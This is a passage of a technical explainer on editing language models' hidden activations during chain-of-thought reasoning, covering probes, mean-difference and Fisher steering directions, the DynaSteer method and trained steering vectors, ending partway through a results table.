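# Editing a language model's hidden activations during chain-of-thought reasoning

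## What it means to edit activations while a model reasons

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by changing its hidden activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. It doesn't require retraining the model or rewording the prompt. Anyone with access to the activations can add values to them before the computation continues. Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, so a researcher can steer them partway through a solution. For example, a researcher could shift a model's activations after the fourth sentence of an algebra solution to change the fifth.

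Editing activations requires access to a model's internals. Outside researchers have this access only for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models with a few billion parameters, far smaller than the strongest systems of 2026.

### How a model writes a chain of thought

Almost all current language models are transformers, which produce text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. The model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for each token in its vocabulary. A sampling rule picks one, the program appends it, and the model runs again on the longer text. A chain of thought of two thousand tokens takes two thousand of these rounds, and each sentence the model writes becomes part of its input for every later one.

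Within a round, the model turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers (96 in GPT-3). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector at each token the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream holds hundreds of numbers in a small model and can hold tens of thousands in a large one. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the newest token into probabilities for the next token.

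A layer has two parts, the attention heads and the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Attention heads move information between tokens by weighting the earlier tokens and copying part of what their streams contain into the current token's stream. The MLP works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their output to the stream, so when a researcher steers the model by adding a vector, later layers process it exactly as they process one that an attention head added.

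### Reading a property and pushing on it

A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts some property from an activation. It multiplies each number in the activation by a learned weight, sums the products, and outputs yes or no depending on the total. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) trained one probe for each attention head in LLaMA-7B, a seven-billion-parameter model, to predict whether an answer was true. They ran the model on 5,918 question-answer pairs, some with true answers and some with false ones, and recorded each head's output at the last token. Probes on many heads did no better than chance, but the best probe classified 83.3% of unseen pairs correctly.

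A steering vector is a direction added to a model's activations. It is usually the average activation over examples that have a property minus the average over examples that lack it. Very little data can be enough. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) subtracted a model's activations on the word "Hate" from its activations on the word "Love". When they added the difference back in, the model responded to a prompt beginning "I hate you because" with a declaration of love.

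*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) explains why a probe and a steering vector differ, even though both are lists of numbers of the same length. Suppose someone rescales all the activations so that the first number is twice as large. The first entry of the steering vector then has to double to produce the same change, while the first weight of the probe has to halve to give the same reading. A direction that works well for reading a property may therefore not change that property when added to the activations.

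The basic edit, in the form Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Search for Truth from Reasoning*, give it, is

h' = h + α · v/‖v‖

where h is the hidden activation, v the steering vector, ‖v‖ its length and α the edit strength. Dividing by the length leaves only the direction, so α alone sets the size of the push. Take an activation with three numbers, h = (1, 2, 2), and a steering vector v = (3, 0, 4). The length of v is 5, so v/‖v‖ is (0.6, 0, 0.8). With α = 2 the edit adds (1.2, 0, 1.6) and gives h' = (2.2, 2, 3.6). The activation itself had length 3, so this is a hard shove. Its extent along v (the first number times 0.6 plus the third times 0.8) goes from 2.2 to 4.2, a rise of exactly α.

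Studies define the strength α differently. Li and colleagues measure it in standard deviations of the activations along the chosen direction, and others don't divide by ‖v‖. If one study reports a strength of 0.1 and another reports 20, readers can't tell from those numbers alone which edit was larger.

All of this relies on the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space and that the concept's intensity is how far the activation extends in that direction. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume this in their method. Yao and colleagues argue that the term covers several different claims. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, add that if a model has more concepts than dimensions, their directions cannot all be at right angles, so changing one concept affects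 others.

### How one edit reaches later tokens

Suppose a researcher edits the activations at a single token and then stops. How could that change an answer five hundred tokens later?

One way an edit can affect later reasoning is through the text. The edit shifts the probabilities for the next token, the sampling rule picks a different word, and that word stays in the input for every later step. Højer, Jarvis and Heinrich (2025) give an example from Mistral-7B-Instruct in *Improving Reasoning Performance in Large Language Models via Representation Engineering*. The problem asks for the total number of bolts in a robe that needs 2 of blue fiber and half as many of white. Without steering, the model adds 2 and 1/2 and answers 2.5. With steering, it begins with the same words but then adds that half as much "is 1 bolt of white fiber". With that clause in the text, the model only has to add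 2 and 1, and it answers 3.

The other way is through memory. To avoid recomputing the whole text every round, the program stores two vectors, a key and a value, for each past token in every attention head at each layer. The key determines how much later tokens attend to that token, and the value is the content they copy. Belitsky, Kopiczko and colleagues (2025) describe in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* how an edit at one layer passes through the remaining layers at the same token and changes the keys and values there, which then affect later tokens. The visible text can stay the same while the stored keys and values differ. In the robe example, the edit could act through both the text and memory, so the example shows what a change through the text looks like but doesn't prove that the text caused the whole effect.

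Huang and Liu (2026), in *When Every Choice Is Correct*, isolated the memory channel. They asked Qwen3-4B to pick an integer from 1 to 30 and added about 1.8 to the value of one MLP neuron at the last token before the answer. This was a small steering edit, since such a neuron adds a fixed vector to the residual stream in proportion to its value. The model wrote "1" first with or without the edit. Huang and Liu then removed the edit, but the next digit still changed, so the edited run produced 15 where the unedited run produced 17. When they swapped the affected keys and values between the two runs, the continuations also swapped. In the two layers that mattered most, replacing only the values accounted for about 54% of the edit's effect on the choice between 7 and 5, and replacing only the keys accounted for about 14%.

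The demonstration is clean, but Huang and Liu chose the prompt because its answer had flipped. Before the edit, the model gave 17 a probability of about 0.60 and 15 about 0.40, much closer than on most of the study's eighteen prompts. On another prompt, the same edit measurably changed the second digit's probabilities, but the answer stayed 17. When to edit also depends on which channel carries more in a long chain of thought, which has to be measured separately.

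### Why reasoning is harder to steer than tone

Quite crude edits to activations can change some behaviors. Turner and colleagues added a "weddings" vector to GPT-2-XL, and at the best layer more than 90% of its continuations mentioned weddings, against about 2% without the vector. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) reports that adding a refusal direction generally made models refuse requests they would otherwise have accepted, strongly in Llama models and less so in Gemma models. The choice of refusal direction does not have to be very precise. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) finds distinct directions for eleven categories of refusal, but steering with any of them leads to much the same trade-off between refusing and refusing too much.

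The same edit is right at every token when the goal is to change whether a model talks about weddings or refuses a request. This isn't true of reasoning, partly because the model hasn't reached its answer yet. The probes of Li and colleagues read activations from text that already contained the answer. Halfway through a derivation, the model has only a partial argument, which may or may not lead to a correct answer. Wang and colleagues therefore define "truth" by where a chain of thought ends up, which means the activation has to contain some information about how the chain will end.

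It is also unclear what the push should do. In another of Højer and colleagues' examples, the unsteered model counts five hours for a candle that burns from 1:00 to 5:00 PM. In Zhang and Viteri's (2024) *Uncovering Latent Chain of Thought Vectors in Large Language Models*, a model forgets that each school in a tournament sent two teams, and so halves the total. In the robe problem, the model took half of the wrong quantity. Steering fixed all three errors, but the corrections share no arithmetic, and a fixed vector cannot contain "four hours, not five". It could plausibly add something generic, such as a tendency to spell out intermediate quantities, which might help at one step but waste tokens or do harm at the next.

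*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) points out that when a model can backtrack, a chain of thought with a correct final answer may still contain mistakes that a later step corrected. How often this happens depends on the task. In *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026), "thinking" models, which write long chains of thought, recovered from detected failures two to three times as often as ordinary instruction-following models on benchmarks that reward step-by-step computation, but the ordinary models recovered more on LogiQA2, a logic benchmark. Early mistakes are especially harmful. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step made a wrong final answer likely, and recovery was harder on complex problems.

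Steering that responds to every apparent error may interrupt a correction the model was about to make, and an edit that changes only the phrasing can also do harm. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (2026) altered single steps in models' own correct chains and let the same model continue. Changes of style, as well as errors of substance, could impair recovery.

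### From truthfulness to reasoning

Turner and colleagues trace activation editing to a 2020 system that used a classifier to perturb a model's activations, and to 2022 work that searched for a separate steering vector for each sentence. Much simpler methods followed in 2023. Li and colleagues shifted selected attention heads in a "truthful" direction, which raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, an instruction-tuned LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1% on a test built around common misconceptions. Turner and colleagues used differences between prompts to control topic, sentiment and toxicity.

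Moving on to reasoning meant adopting its tests, and a handful of them recur throughout this literature:

- GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, 1,319 in the test set, such as how many clips Natalia sold in two months if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May.
- MATH-500 is a set of 500 harder problems in the style of school mathematics competitions.
- AMC23 takes 40 problems from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions for school students.
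- AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a harder contest with 30 problems a year, so "AIME24" means the 2024 problems.
- HumanEval+ asks for 164 short Python programs and checks each by running it against tests.

The sizes are worth remembering: a single problem is worth 2.5 percentage points on AMC23 and 3.3 on AIME.

Zhang and Viteri ran a model on roughly 300 questions twice, once with an instruction to think step by step and once with an instruction to answer immediately, and used the difference in average activations as a steering vector. Adding this vector to the model's activations made it reason step by step without an instruction to do so. Llama3 8B Instruct scored 79.2% on GSM8K with the vector, against 73.9% with an ordinary step-by-step prompt. Their results table leaves out the model with neither the step-by-step prompt nor the vector, so it doesn't show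 how much the vector contributed by itself.

In *Unlocking General Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to elicit longer reasoning that includes planning, checking and backtracking. They computed one vector by subtracting the average activation of short chains from that of long ones, and built a second from solved examples similar to the question. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on AIME24 rose from 13.3% to 26.7%, a gain of only four problems.

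Højer and colleagues tried to capture good reasoning in a vector by contrasting successful examples with unsuccessful ones. Unsuccessful examples were hard to define. They tried wrong answers and also strings of 75 random characters, though a contrast with random characters surely picks up a lot besides reasoning. Accuracy on GSM8K improved in Mistral-7B-Instruct, but it fluctuated with the steering strength α, and the gain came at negative α. The negative sign is not surprising, because they extracted the direction with principal component analysis, which leaves the sign arbitrary. A vector from bAbI, a set of toy deduction puzzles about which animals fear which, raised GSM8K accuracy by almost the same amount. They take this as a sign that reasoning tasks share something, but the vector could equally reflect something shared by coherent answers of any kind.

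### Once, throughout, or at chosen steps

These early methods also differ in where they apply the edit. Turner and colleagues add their vector only at some positions in the prompt, while Li and colleagues apply their edit at every token of the answer. Zhang and Viteri tried both approaches and needed very different strengths. In Llama3 8B, they used a coefficient of 20 for a single edit at the prompt and 1 for an edit at every token. Both averaged 71.5% over four benchmarks. The averages for Mistral 7B were also close, but the single edit did better on science questions (66.6% against 62.7%) and constant editing did better on a broad academic exam (52.3% against 48.2%).

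The coefficient needs to be smaller because the effects of repeated edits accumulate. Belitsky and colleagues call the result "oversteering" and avoid it by changing the stored keys and values once, at the end of the prompt, where no later layer will process them again. The gains were uneven. For Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 74.3% to 79.3% on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, but fell from 68.5% to 67.2% on GSM8K.

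Tang and colleagues apply the vector for long reasoning to the first token, because every later token can attend to it, and the vector for the subject matter to the last token, because there it influences the next token without changing the encoding of earlier ones. Another option is to edit only the chain of thought and leave the final reply unedited. In several tests of risky choice in *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), this had broadly the same effect as editing both.

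None of these schemes adjusts the edit to how the solution is going, so a model that has just made a mistake gets the same push as one that is a line away from the right answer. Editing only at chosen reasoning steps is meant to address this. In the system of Wang and colleagues, the model drafts a sentence, and the program measures how uncertain the model was about its tokens. If the uncertainty is low, the sentence stays. If it is high and the solution is still at an early stage, the program discards the draft and has the model write the sentence again with the edit switched on. For this extra control, the researcher needs to find in the activations both a direction to push in and a sign, readable before the answer exists, of which sentences to rewrite.

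## Finding a direction that separates correct from incorrect reasoning

Pushing a solution toward the right answer requires examples of a model reasoning well and badly, and a direction in activation space that separates them. Wang and colleagues' DynaSteer finds such directions before the test begins. It splits chains of thought into sentences, labels each sentence correct or incorrect, and records the model's activations at the end of the sentence. It then picks the attention heads where the two classes are easiest to tell apart and computes directions for those heads. Wang and colleagues built it for models with 1.7, 3 and 8 billion parameters. Most other evidence on these steps also comes from small models, though a few studies use models with up to 31 or 70 billion parameters.

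### Labeling a step by what follows it

The easiest way to label a reasoning step is by whether the whole chain ended in the right answer, but this labels many correct steps as incorrect. If a forty-sentence solution goes wrong only in the last sentence, the other thirty-nine are also labeled incorrect.

Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, point out that a model can answer wrongly because the problem is too hard for it, because it was unlucky on a problem it could solve on another attempt, or because one step ruined a solution that was going well. Using Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and hard mathematics problems, they trained a probe on whether final answers were correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.81, meaning it scored a random correct chain above a random incorrect one 81% of the time. But for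 the 8B model, it rated 81% of the chains ruined by a single step as probably correct, compared with 47% of those where another attempt could have succeeded. A second probe, trained partly on what happened when the model continued from different points in failed chains, tended to rank these two kinds of failure in the opposite order. The two probes also differed in their training schedule and in which steps they could see, so the difference in labels may not fully explain the reversal.

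A rollout is one complete continuation that the model writes from a given point in a solution. A program checks each rollout's answer, and the fraction of K rollouts that succeed estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from that point. If a solution sets up the right equation and then gets a sign wrong, most rollouts from before the error succeed and almost none from after it do, so the drop in the success rate shows where the solution failed.

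DynaSteer uses a strict version of this labeling method. As the model works through training problems, DynaSteer finds sentence ends where next-token entropy (the model's uncertainty about its next token) is high and samples ten rollouts from each. It labels the sentence correct if all ten reach the right answer and incorrect if all ten fail, and it discards sentences with mixed results.

If each rollout from a sentence succeeds with probability p, all ten succeed with probability p¹⁰, which is about 0.1% when p is 0.5 and 35% when p is 0.9. Requiring all ten to succeed therefore excludes nearly all sentences whose rollouts succeed only half the time, but rollouts from a sentence labeled correct may still fail one time in ten.

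The filter gives clean classes, but it also removes the sentences from which the model could still reach either a correct or an incorrect answer, where steering seems most likely to matter. DynaSteer therefore learns its directions from cases that were nearly settled. At test time, it runs no rollouts and applies these directions to uncertain sentences, including some that the filter would have discarded in training.

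Ten failures also don't show that the sentence caused them, because the problem may have been too hard for the model from the start. Subhnil and colleagues checked for this by also running rollouts from the bare problem, and more than half of their incorrect chains came from problems that the model almost never solved from any point. Wang and colleagues took their examples from the training sets of GSM8K and MATH (the larger collection behind MATH-500), which are probably easier for these models, so their share of such chains may be smaller. Still, a probe could score well on these labels just by recognizing hard problems. DynaSteer later compares correct and incorrect sentences from the same context, which should remove much of this effect, but it chooses its attention heads with probes trained on the whole labeled set.

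Another way to label an activation is to test its effect in a different run. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses patching, which copies an activation from a chain of thought over the one in a run where the model answers directly. The label records whether the model now gets the answer right. On average, it did for 17% of the activations in LLaMA 3.1 8B and 28% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Patching is closer to steering than a rollout is, because it changes the activation and leaves the text alone.

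### What the probes could read

Wang and colleagues used the labels to train a linear probe on each attention head to predict whether the reasoning would end in a correct answer. When they cut chains off at arbitrary tokens, accuracy leveled off near 55%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing if the classes were balanced. Several heads exceeded 69% when the chains were cut only at sentence ends. Accuracy reached about 78% when they sorted the sentences into groups with similar activations and trained separate probes for each group.

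Wang and colleagues conclude from the first comparison that truth is a property of complete sentences, not single tokens. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) offers some independent support. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and a true version with Toronto in place of Chicago. They copied activations from the true version into the false one, one position and layer at a time, to see which copies made the model more likely to label the false statement true. The positions that mattered were the city name, the statement's last word, the punctuation after it, and the very end of the prompt. The model seems to gather information about a whole statement at its end.

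But the jump from 55% to 69% could arise simply because the probe has less irrelevant variation to deal with at sentence ends. A sentence nearly always ends in one of a few punctuation marks, while an arbitrary token can be any word or number. When Marks and Tegmark read activations at the last word instead of the punctuation, the main pattern was sometimes the word itself, with statements ending in "China" grouped together whether they were true or false. Testing probes at other recurring tokens, such as commas or equals signs, would help separate the two explanations.

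### Do different kinds of reasoning need different directions?

The sorting step is based on a guess that a correct plan and correct arithmetic produce different activation patterns in the model. DynaSteer groups these patterns with k-means clustering rather than labeling them by hand. K-means divides vectors into a chosen number of groups so that each vector is close to its group's average.

The best evidence that kinds of reasoning look different comes from Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*. They divided correct solutions into passages and had GPT-5 label each with one of eight operations:

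- extracting information from the problem
- translating it into formal notation
- breaking the problem into parts
- recalling a formula
- deduction
- algebraic manipulation
- arithmetic
- giving the final answer

GPT-5's labels are approximate, matching those of most human annotators on 64 of 84 sampled passages. Probes could still distinguish the operations in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-31B, most clearly in the middle layers.

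Different operations use different words, so a probe could be picking up vocabulary. In Qwen3-8B, a classifier given only the words reached an average AUROC of 0.849, and one given only the passage's position in the solution reached 0.718. The probe on activations reached 0.937. Jeong and colleagues also looked at words that appear in more than one operation. The activations for these words were mostly mixed together in early layers but separated by operation in the middle layers. When the researchers blocked attention from the first token of a passage to the thirty tokens before it, the signal for that passage's operation weakened, so part of that signal comes from the preceding reasoning.

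Probes trained on correct solutions can identify the operation a model is performing, such as addition, almost as well when the model gets it wrong. Their AUROC was 0.955 on passages with factual errors and 0.971 on comparable passages without them. Activations therefore vary a great deal for reasons unrelated to correctness, and a single correctness probe has to find its signal among that variation.

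This supports the motive for clustering, but DynaSteer rests on the stronger claim that the direction from incorrect to correct differs between kinds of reasoning. If the direction were the same for all of them, subtracting each group's average activation and using one direction would be enough. Jeong and colleagues didn't test whether the direction differs, and they didn't steer with their vectors.

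The rise from 69% to 78% doesn't settle the question either. Several probes have more adjustable weights than one, so they can fit more chance patterns in the data. The groups may also contain different shares of correct sentences. If 78% of the sentences in a group were correct, a probe that always predicted "correct" would score 78% on it. Training separate probes on random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the rise comes from the extra weights. Comparing each probe's accuracy with the score from always predicting its group's most common label would account for the different shares of correct sentences.

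### Ruling out easier explanations

Sentences from the same solution share a topic, notation and much of their context, so their activations are strongly correlated. If some are in the training data and others in the test data, a probe can do well by recognizing the problem. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* avoids this by dividing the questions into five groups and testing each group with a probe trained on the other four. Subhnil and colleagues also keep all attempts at one problem on the same side of the split. Wang and colleagues don't report a split of this kind, so some of their 78% could come from test problems that also appear in the training data.

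Subhnil and colleagues built a classifier from eleven features of the written solution, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. It predicted the final answer's correctness with an AUROC of 0.78 for the 4B model and 0.77 for the 8B model, close to the 0.81 achieved by the probe on activations. The gap was statistically reliable but smaller than the 0.05 they had set in advance as the minimum meaningful difference. This matters for steering because a direction that mostly tracks backtracking may change how often the model backtracks without improving its reasoning.

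A probe can also learn to recognize the source of its examples instead of the type of reasoning. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, trained probes on Qwen3-14B to distinguish deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning, with each type drawn from its own benchmark. The probes were 100% accurate, and so were probes that predicted which benchmark a question came from. When the researchers removed everything in the activations that a linear model could predict from the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length, accuracy fell to chance. This was inevitable because each type of reasoning came from exactly one benchmark, so removing the benchmark also removed the label. The setup therefore can't distinguish reasoning from format, and the three types may still be represented differently inside the model.

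The steering test is better evidence. The researchers took the difference between the average activations of two reasoning types and added it to the model's activations, then did the same with twenty random directions of equal size. The chosen direction scored 40.0% on their measure of accuracy, against an average of 31.7% for the random ones, but a gap that large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.286). Although the chosen direction classified perfectly, the test did not show that steering with it gives higher accuracy than steering with a random one.

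DynaSteer could have a milder form of the benchmark problem. GSM8K is easier than MATH, so it probably makes up a larger share of the sentences labeled correct than of those labeled incorrect. The two classes may therefore differ partly because grade-school word problems differ from competition mathematics.

DynaSteer uses its probes only to choose where to intervene. Following Li and colleagues, it ranks attention heads by probe accuracy and edits the highest-ranked ones. Wang and colleagues got their best results with 32 heads. They tried a more complex probe, which raised probe accuracy from about 78% to 84%, but the steered model did no better on the benchmarks. They expected this because DynaSteer computes steering directions separately, after it has chosen the heads.

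### The mean difference

The simplest direction is the mean difference, the usual recipe for a steering vector. With μ⁺ and μ⁻ for the averages over correct and incorrect sentences, it is

δ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

The difference of means, μ⁺ − μ⁻, is a good choice because it is the single vector that best moves incorrect activations toward correct ones, as measured by squared distance. If each incorrect activation hᵢ⁻ is paired with a correct one hᵢ⁺, the best vector v to add to all the incorrect activations minimizes Σ‖hᵢ⁺ − (hᵢ⁻ + v)‖². Setting the derivative with respect to v to zero gives Σ(hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻ − v) = 0, so v is the average of the differences hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻. This average equals μ⁺ − μ⁻ however the examples are paired.

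*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) uses this goal to compare the mean difference with other methods. Principal component analysis, which Højer and colleagues used, finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, which need not be the direction from incorrect to correct reasoning. A trained classifier may find roughly the right direction but give it the wrong length, especially with few examples.

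### The Fisher direction

The mean difference ignores how spread out each class is. When the class averages of one number in the activation differ by 1, that number predicts a sentence's class much better if it varies little from sentence to sentence within each class than if it varies widely.

Fisher's linear discriminant analysis, a statistical method from 1936, takes the spread into account. It turns each activation h into a single number, w·h, and chooses the direction w that best separates the two classes. The gap between the class averages is then w·δ. The variance within a class is wᵀΣw, where Σ is the within-class covariance matrix, a table of how much each number varies among sentences of the same class and how the numbers vary together. The method maximizes the squared gap divided by the variance:

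J(w) = (w·δ)² / (wᵀΣw)

At the maximum the gradient is zero, which gives

(wᵀΣw) δ = (w·δ) Σw

The two expressions in parentheses are ordinary numbers, so Σw must point in the same direction as δ. Multiplying by the inverse of Σ gives the Fisher direction, w = Σ⁻¹δ. Its length is arbitrary because rescaling w leaves J unchanged.

Suppose each activation has only two numbers, and both are on average 1 higher for correct sentences than for incorrect ones, so δ = (1, 1). Within each class, the first number has a variance of 4, the second has a variance of 0.25, and the two vary independently. Dividing each entry of δ by the variance of the corresponding number gives the Fisher direction, w = (1/4, 1/0.25) = (0.25, 4).

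| Direction | Gap between averages | Variance within a class | Squared gap / variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference (1, 1) | 2 | 4.25 | 0.94 |
| Fisher (0.25, 4) | 4.25 | 4.25 | 4.25 |

If both classes follow bell curves, a cutoff halfway between the averages would classify about 69% of sentences correctly along the mean difference and about 85% along the Fisher direction. The Fisher direction does better because it gives most of the weight to the number that varies less.

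Real activations have far more than two dimensions, which makes Σ hard to estimate. If there are fewer examples than dimensions, Σ has no inverse. DynaSteer therefore uses shrinkage, which replaces Σ with (1 − ζ)Σ + ζI. I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and ζ is a number between 0 and 1 that a standard formula computes from the data. In the example, ζ = 0.5 changes the variances to 2.5 and 0.625 and the direction to (0.4, 1.6). At ζ = 1 the result is the mean difference again, so DynaSteer's direction lies between those of the two methods, at a point that depends on ζ.

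### Why the best direction for reading may be the wrong one to push

The Fisher direction gives more weight to numbers that normally vary little. That makes sense for classification, but pushing along it concentrates the edit on those numbers. In the example, adding the mean difference moves the average incorrect activation by (1, 1), onto the average correct one. A push of the same length along the Fisher direction moves it by about (0.09, 1.41). The first number barely changes, while the second moves almost three of its standard deviations and overshoots the correct average, so the result may be an activation the model rarely produces.

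Marks and Tegmark use the mean difference between true and false statements to intervene on activations, and a different direction to classify statements. Suppose a model represents truth along one direction and an unrelated property along another, and the two are not at right angles. The best classifier tilts away from the unrelated property, so its direction is no longer the truth direction. The mean difference is unaffected because the unrelated property has the same average in both classes and cancels out. To classify new statements like those in the training data, they multiply the mean difference by the inverse covariance matrix Σ⁻¹, which gives the Fisher direction.

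The researchers tested how well different directions could change a model's judgments. They asked the model to label statements such as "The Spanish word 'fruta' means 'goat'" as true or false, and shifted its activations at the end of each statement along a direction learned from other statements. A score of 0 means the shift had no effect, and 1 means the model became as confident that false statements were true as it was for true statements. With directions learned from statements about cities, the mean difference scored 0.77 in LLaMA-2-13B, while a direction from logistic regression, a standard classifier, scored 0.13. The two classified these statements about equally well. The researchers had also scaled each shift so that the probe using that direction would score the average false statement the same as the average true one. The logistic regression shift would therefore have completely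 changed that probe's output, but it hardly changed the model's answers.

The advantage was much smaller in LLaMA-2-70B, at 0.58 against 0.55, and logistic regression was better at turning true statements into false ones in that model, at 0.99 against 0.89. In the 13B model, a mean difference learned from text unrelated to truth, with likely and unlikely last words, still scored 0.70. Probable Spanish translations tend to be true, so this direction may have worked by tracking probability. A successful intervention therefore doesn't prove that the direction represents truth.

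EleutherAI gives a mathematical argument for using the mean difference, δ. Nobody knows how the model computes a concept from its activations. Suppose it uses a weighted sum with unknown weights β, and that this sum predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess. Then β·δ must be positive, so a push along δ always raises the sum. No other direction has this guarantee. In the example, if the model's weights are (3, −1), a push along the mean-difference direction (1, 1) raises the sum by 2, while a push along the Fisher direction (0.25, 4) lowers it by 3.25. The guarantee covers only the sign of the effect, so the effect could still be tiny.

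Taking the mean difference cancels out an unrelated property only if that property is equally common in both classes. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tests this by making a topic more common in one class than in the other. The steering vector from a mean-based method then had a cosine similarity of 0.849 with the topic direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A method that also used the covariance within each class reduced this to 0.071. If DynaSteer's correct sentences do come disproportionately from GSM8K, its mean differences could pick up features of grade-school word problems in the same way, and using covariance might help remove them.

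Whether the choice matters depends on the data. *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) proves that the two directions coincide only if δ is an eigenvector of Σ, a vector that Σ stretches without turning. This is true, for example, when all the numbers vary independently and by the same amount. In the worked example, the directions are about 41 degrees apart.

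*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compares the mean difference with the direction found by logistic regression in two models. The two directions were almost identical for compassion, with average cosine similarities of 0.99 and 0.98. The similarity fell to 0.80 for honesty in Qwen, where the classes overlapped more. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares the mean difference with the Fisher direction across 36 datasets. Separation along the mean difference did not significantly predict separation along the Fisher direction. Classes that are hard to tell apart often overlap less along the Fisher direction. Correct and incorrect reasoning overlap a lot, so the choice of direction probably matters here.

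DynaSteer uses the Fisher direction both to read the activation and to push it. Wang and colleagues report better benchmark scores with it than with the mean difference, which is some evidence against always pushing along the mean difference. But their main argument is that the Fisher direction makes it easier to leave correct reasoning alone, which concerns reading rather than pushing. They don't test using the Fisher direction to decide whether the model needs a push and then pushing along the mean difference.

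### Letting the activation set the strength

DynaSteer sets the size of each push from the activation it is about to edit. It projects the activation onto the Fisher direction and compares the result with the projections of correct sentences in the training data:

strength = α · tanh(ReLU((μ − h)/σ))

Here h is the projection of the current activation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the correct sentences' projections. The fraction measures how many standard deviations h is below μ. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so an activation above the mean gets no push. Tanh rises steeply at first and then levels off at 1, so the push never exceeds α. The push is 0.46α for an activation half a standard deviation below the mean, 0.76α at one standard deviation, and 0.96α at two.

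A push that grows with a sentence's distance below the correct mean disturbs correct reasoning less than a constant push does. But if the projections of correct sentences follow a bell curve, half of them lie below their own mean and still get some push. The average over all correct sentences is about 0.28α. Less overlap between the classes helps, because incorrect sentences then lie further below the correct mean and get a larger push by comparison. Wang and colleagues found that with the mean difference, the average push on correct reasoning was 0.394 times the average push on incorrect reasoning. The Fisher direction reduced this ratio.

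Unlike the basic edit, Wang and colleagues' final formula doesn't divide the direction by its length, so the maximum push depends on that length as well as on α. In the worked example, the Fisher direction is almost three times as long as the mean difference, so the same α would give a much larger push.

Wang and colleagues grouped the activations of individual sentences for the probing experiment, but for steering, DynaSteer groups the differences between correct and incorrect activations from the same context and computes one Fisher direction for each group. During a test, the model has produced only one activation, so there is no difference to assign to a group. At the early, uncertain sentences where it intervenes, DynaSteer therefore calculates a strength for every group's direction and adds the scaled directions together.

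An arithmetic step can be pushed along a direction learned from planning. If arithmetic normally lies two standard deviations below the mean of correct planning along that direction, the formula applies 96% of the maximum push to a correct calculation. The probes that reached 78% avoided this problem because each was used only on sentences from its own group.

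## Training a steering vector or taking one from learned features

Comparing correct and incorrect sentences gives a direction but doesn't test whether steering along it improves answers. A researcher can instead train a vector based on the results it produces, compute a new edit from each activation, take a direction from a network that splits activations into features, or translate a written description of the desired change into a vector. These methods differ in what they need beforehand and in how much computation they add while the model generates text.

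| Source of the edit | Preparation | Extra work during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean difference | Labeled examples | Adding a vector |
| Trained vector | Problems with checkable answers, thousands of sampled solutions per training step | Adding a vector |
| Optimized activation | Labeled examples, a trained classifier | Up to 200 gradient steps per edit |
| Learned editing network | Problems with known answers, one or more trained networks | Running the networks, sometimes a second pass over the prompt |
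| Autoencoder feature | An autoencoder for that model and layer, examples for choosing a feature | Adding a vector |
| Rewritten explanation | Two trained models that translate between activations and text | Adding a vector |

### Training a vector while the weights stay frozen

Developers often train reasoning models with reinforcement learning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the answers, and training changes the weights to make successful solutions more likely. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) used this procedure but froze every weight. They trained only one vector per layer and added it to the residual stream at every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation, so the vectors contain about 131,000 trainable numbers, compared with the model's eight billion weights.

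They tested four models on GSM8K and MATH-500 and compared the vectors with reinforcement learning on all the weights. With training and test problems from the same collection, the scores in percent were:

| Model | Test | Untrained | Vectors only | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | GSM8K | 0.6 | 73.8 | 78.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | MATH | 1.5 | 51.4 | 44.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | GSM8K | 29.3 | 79.9 | 86.5 |
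| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | MATH | 28.7 | 65.3 | 70.4 |
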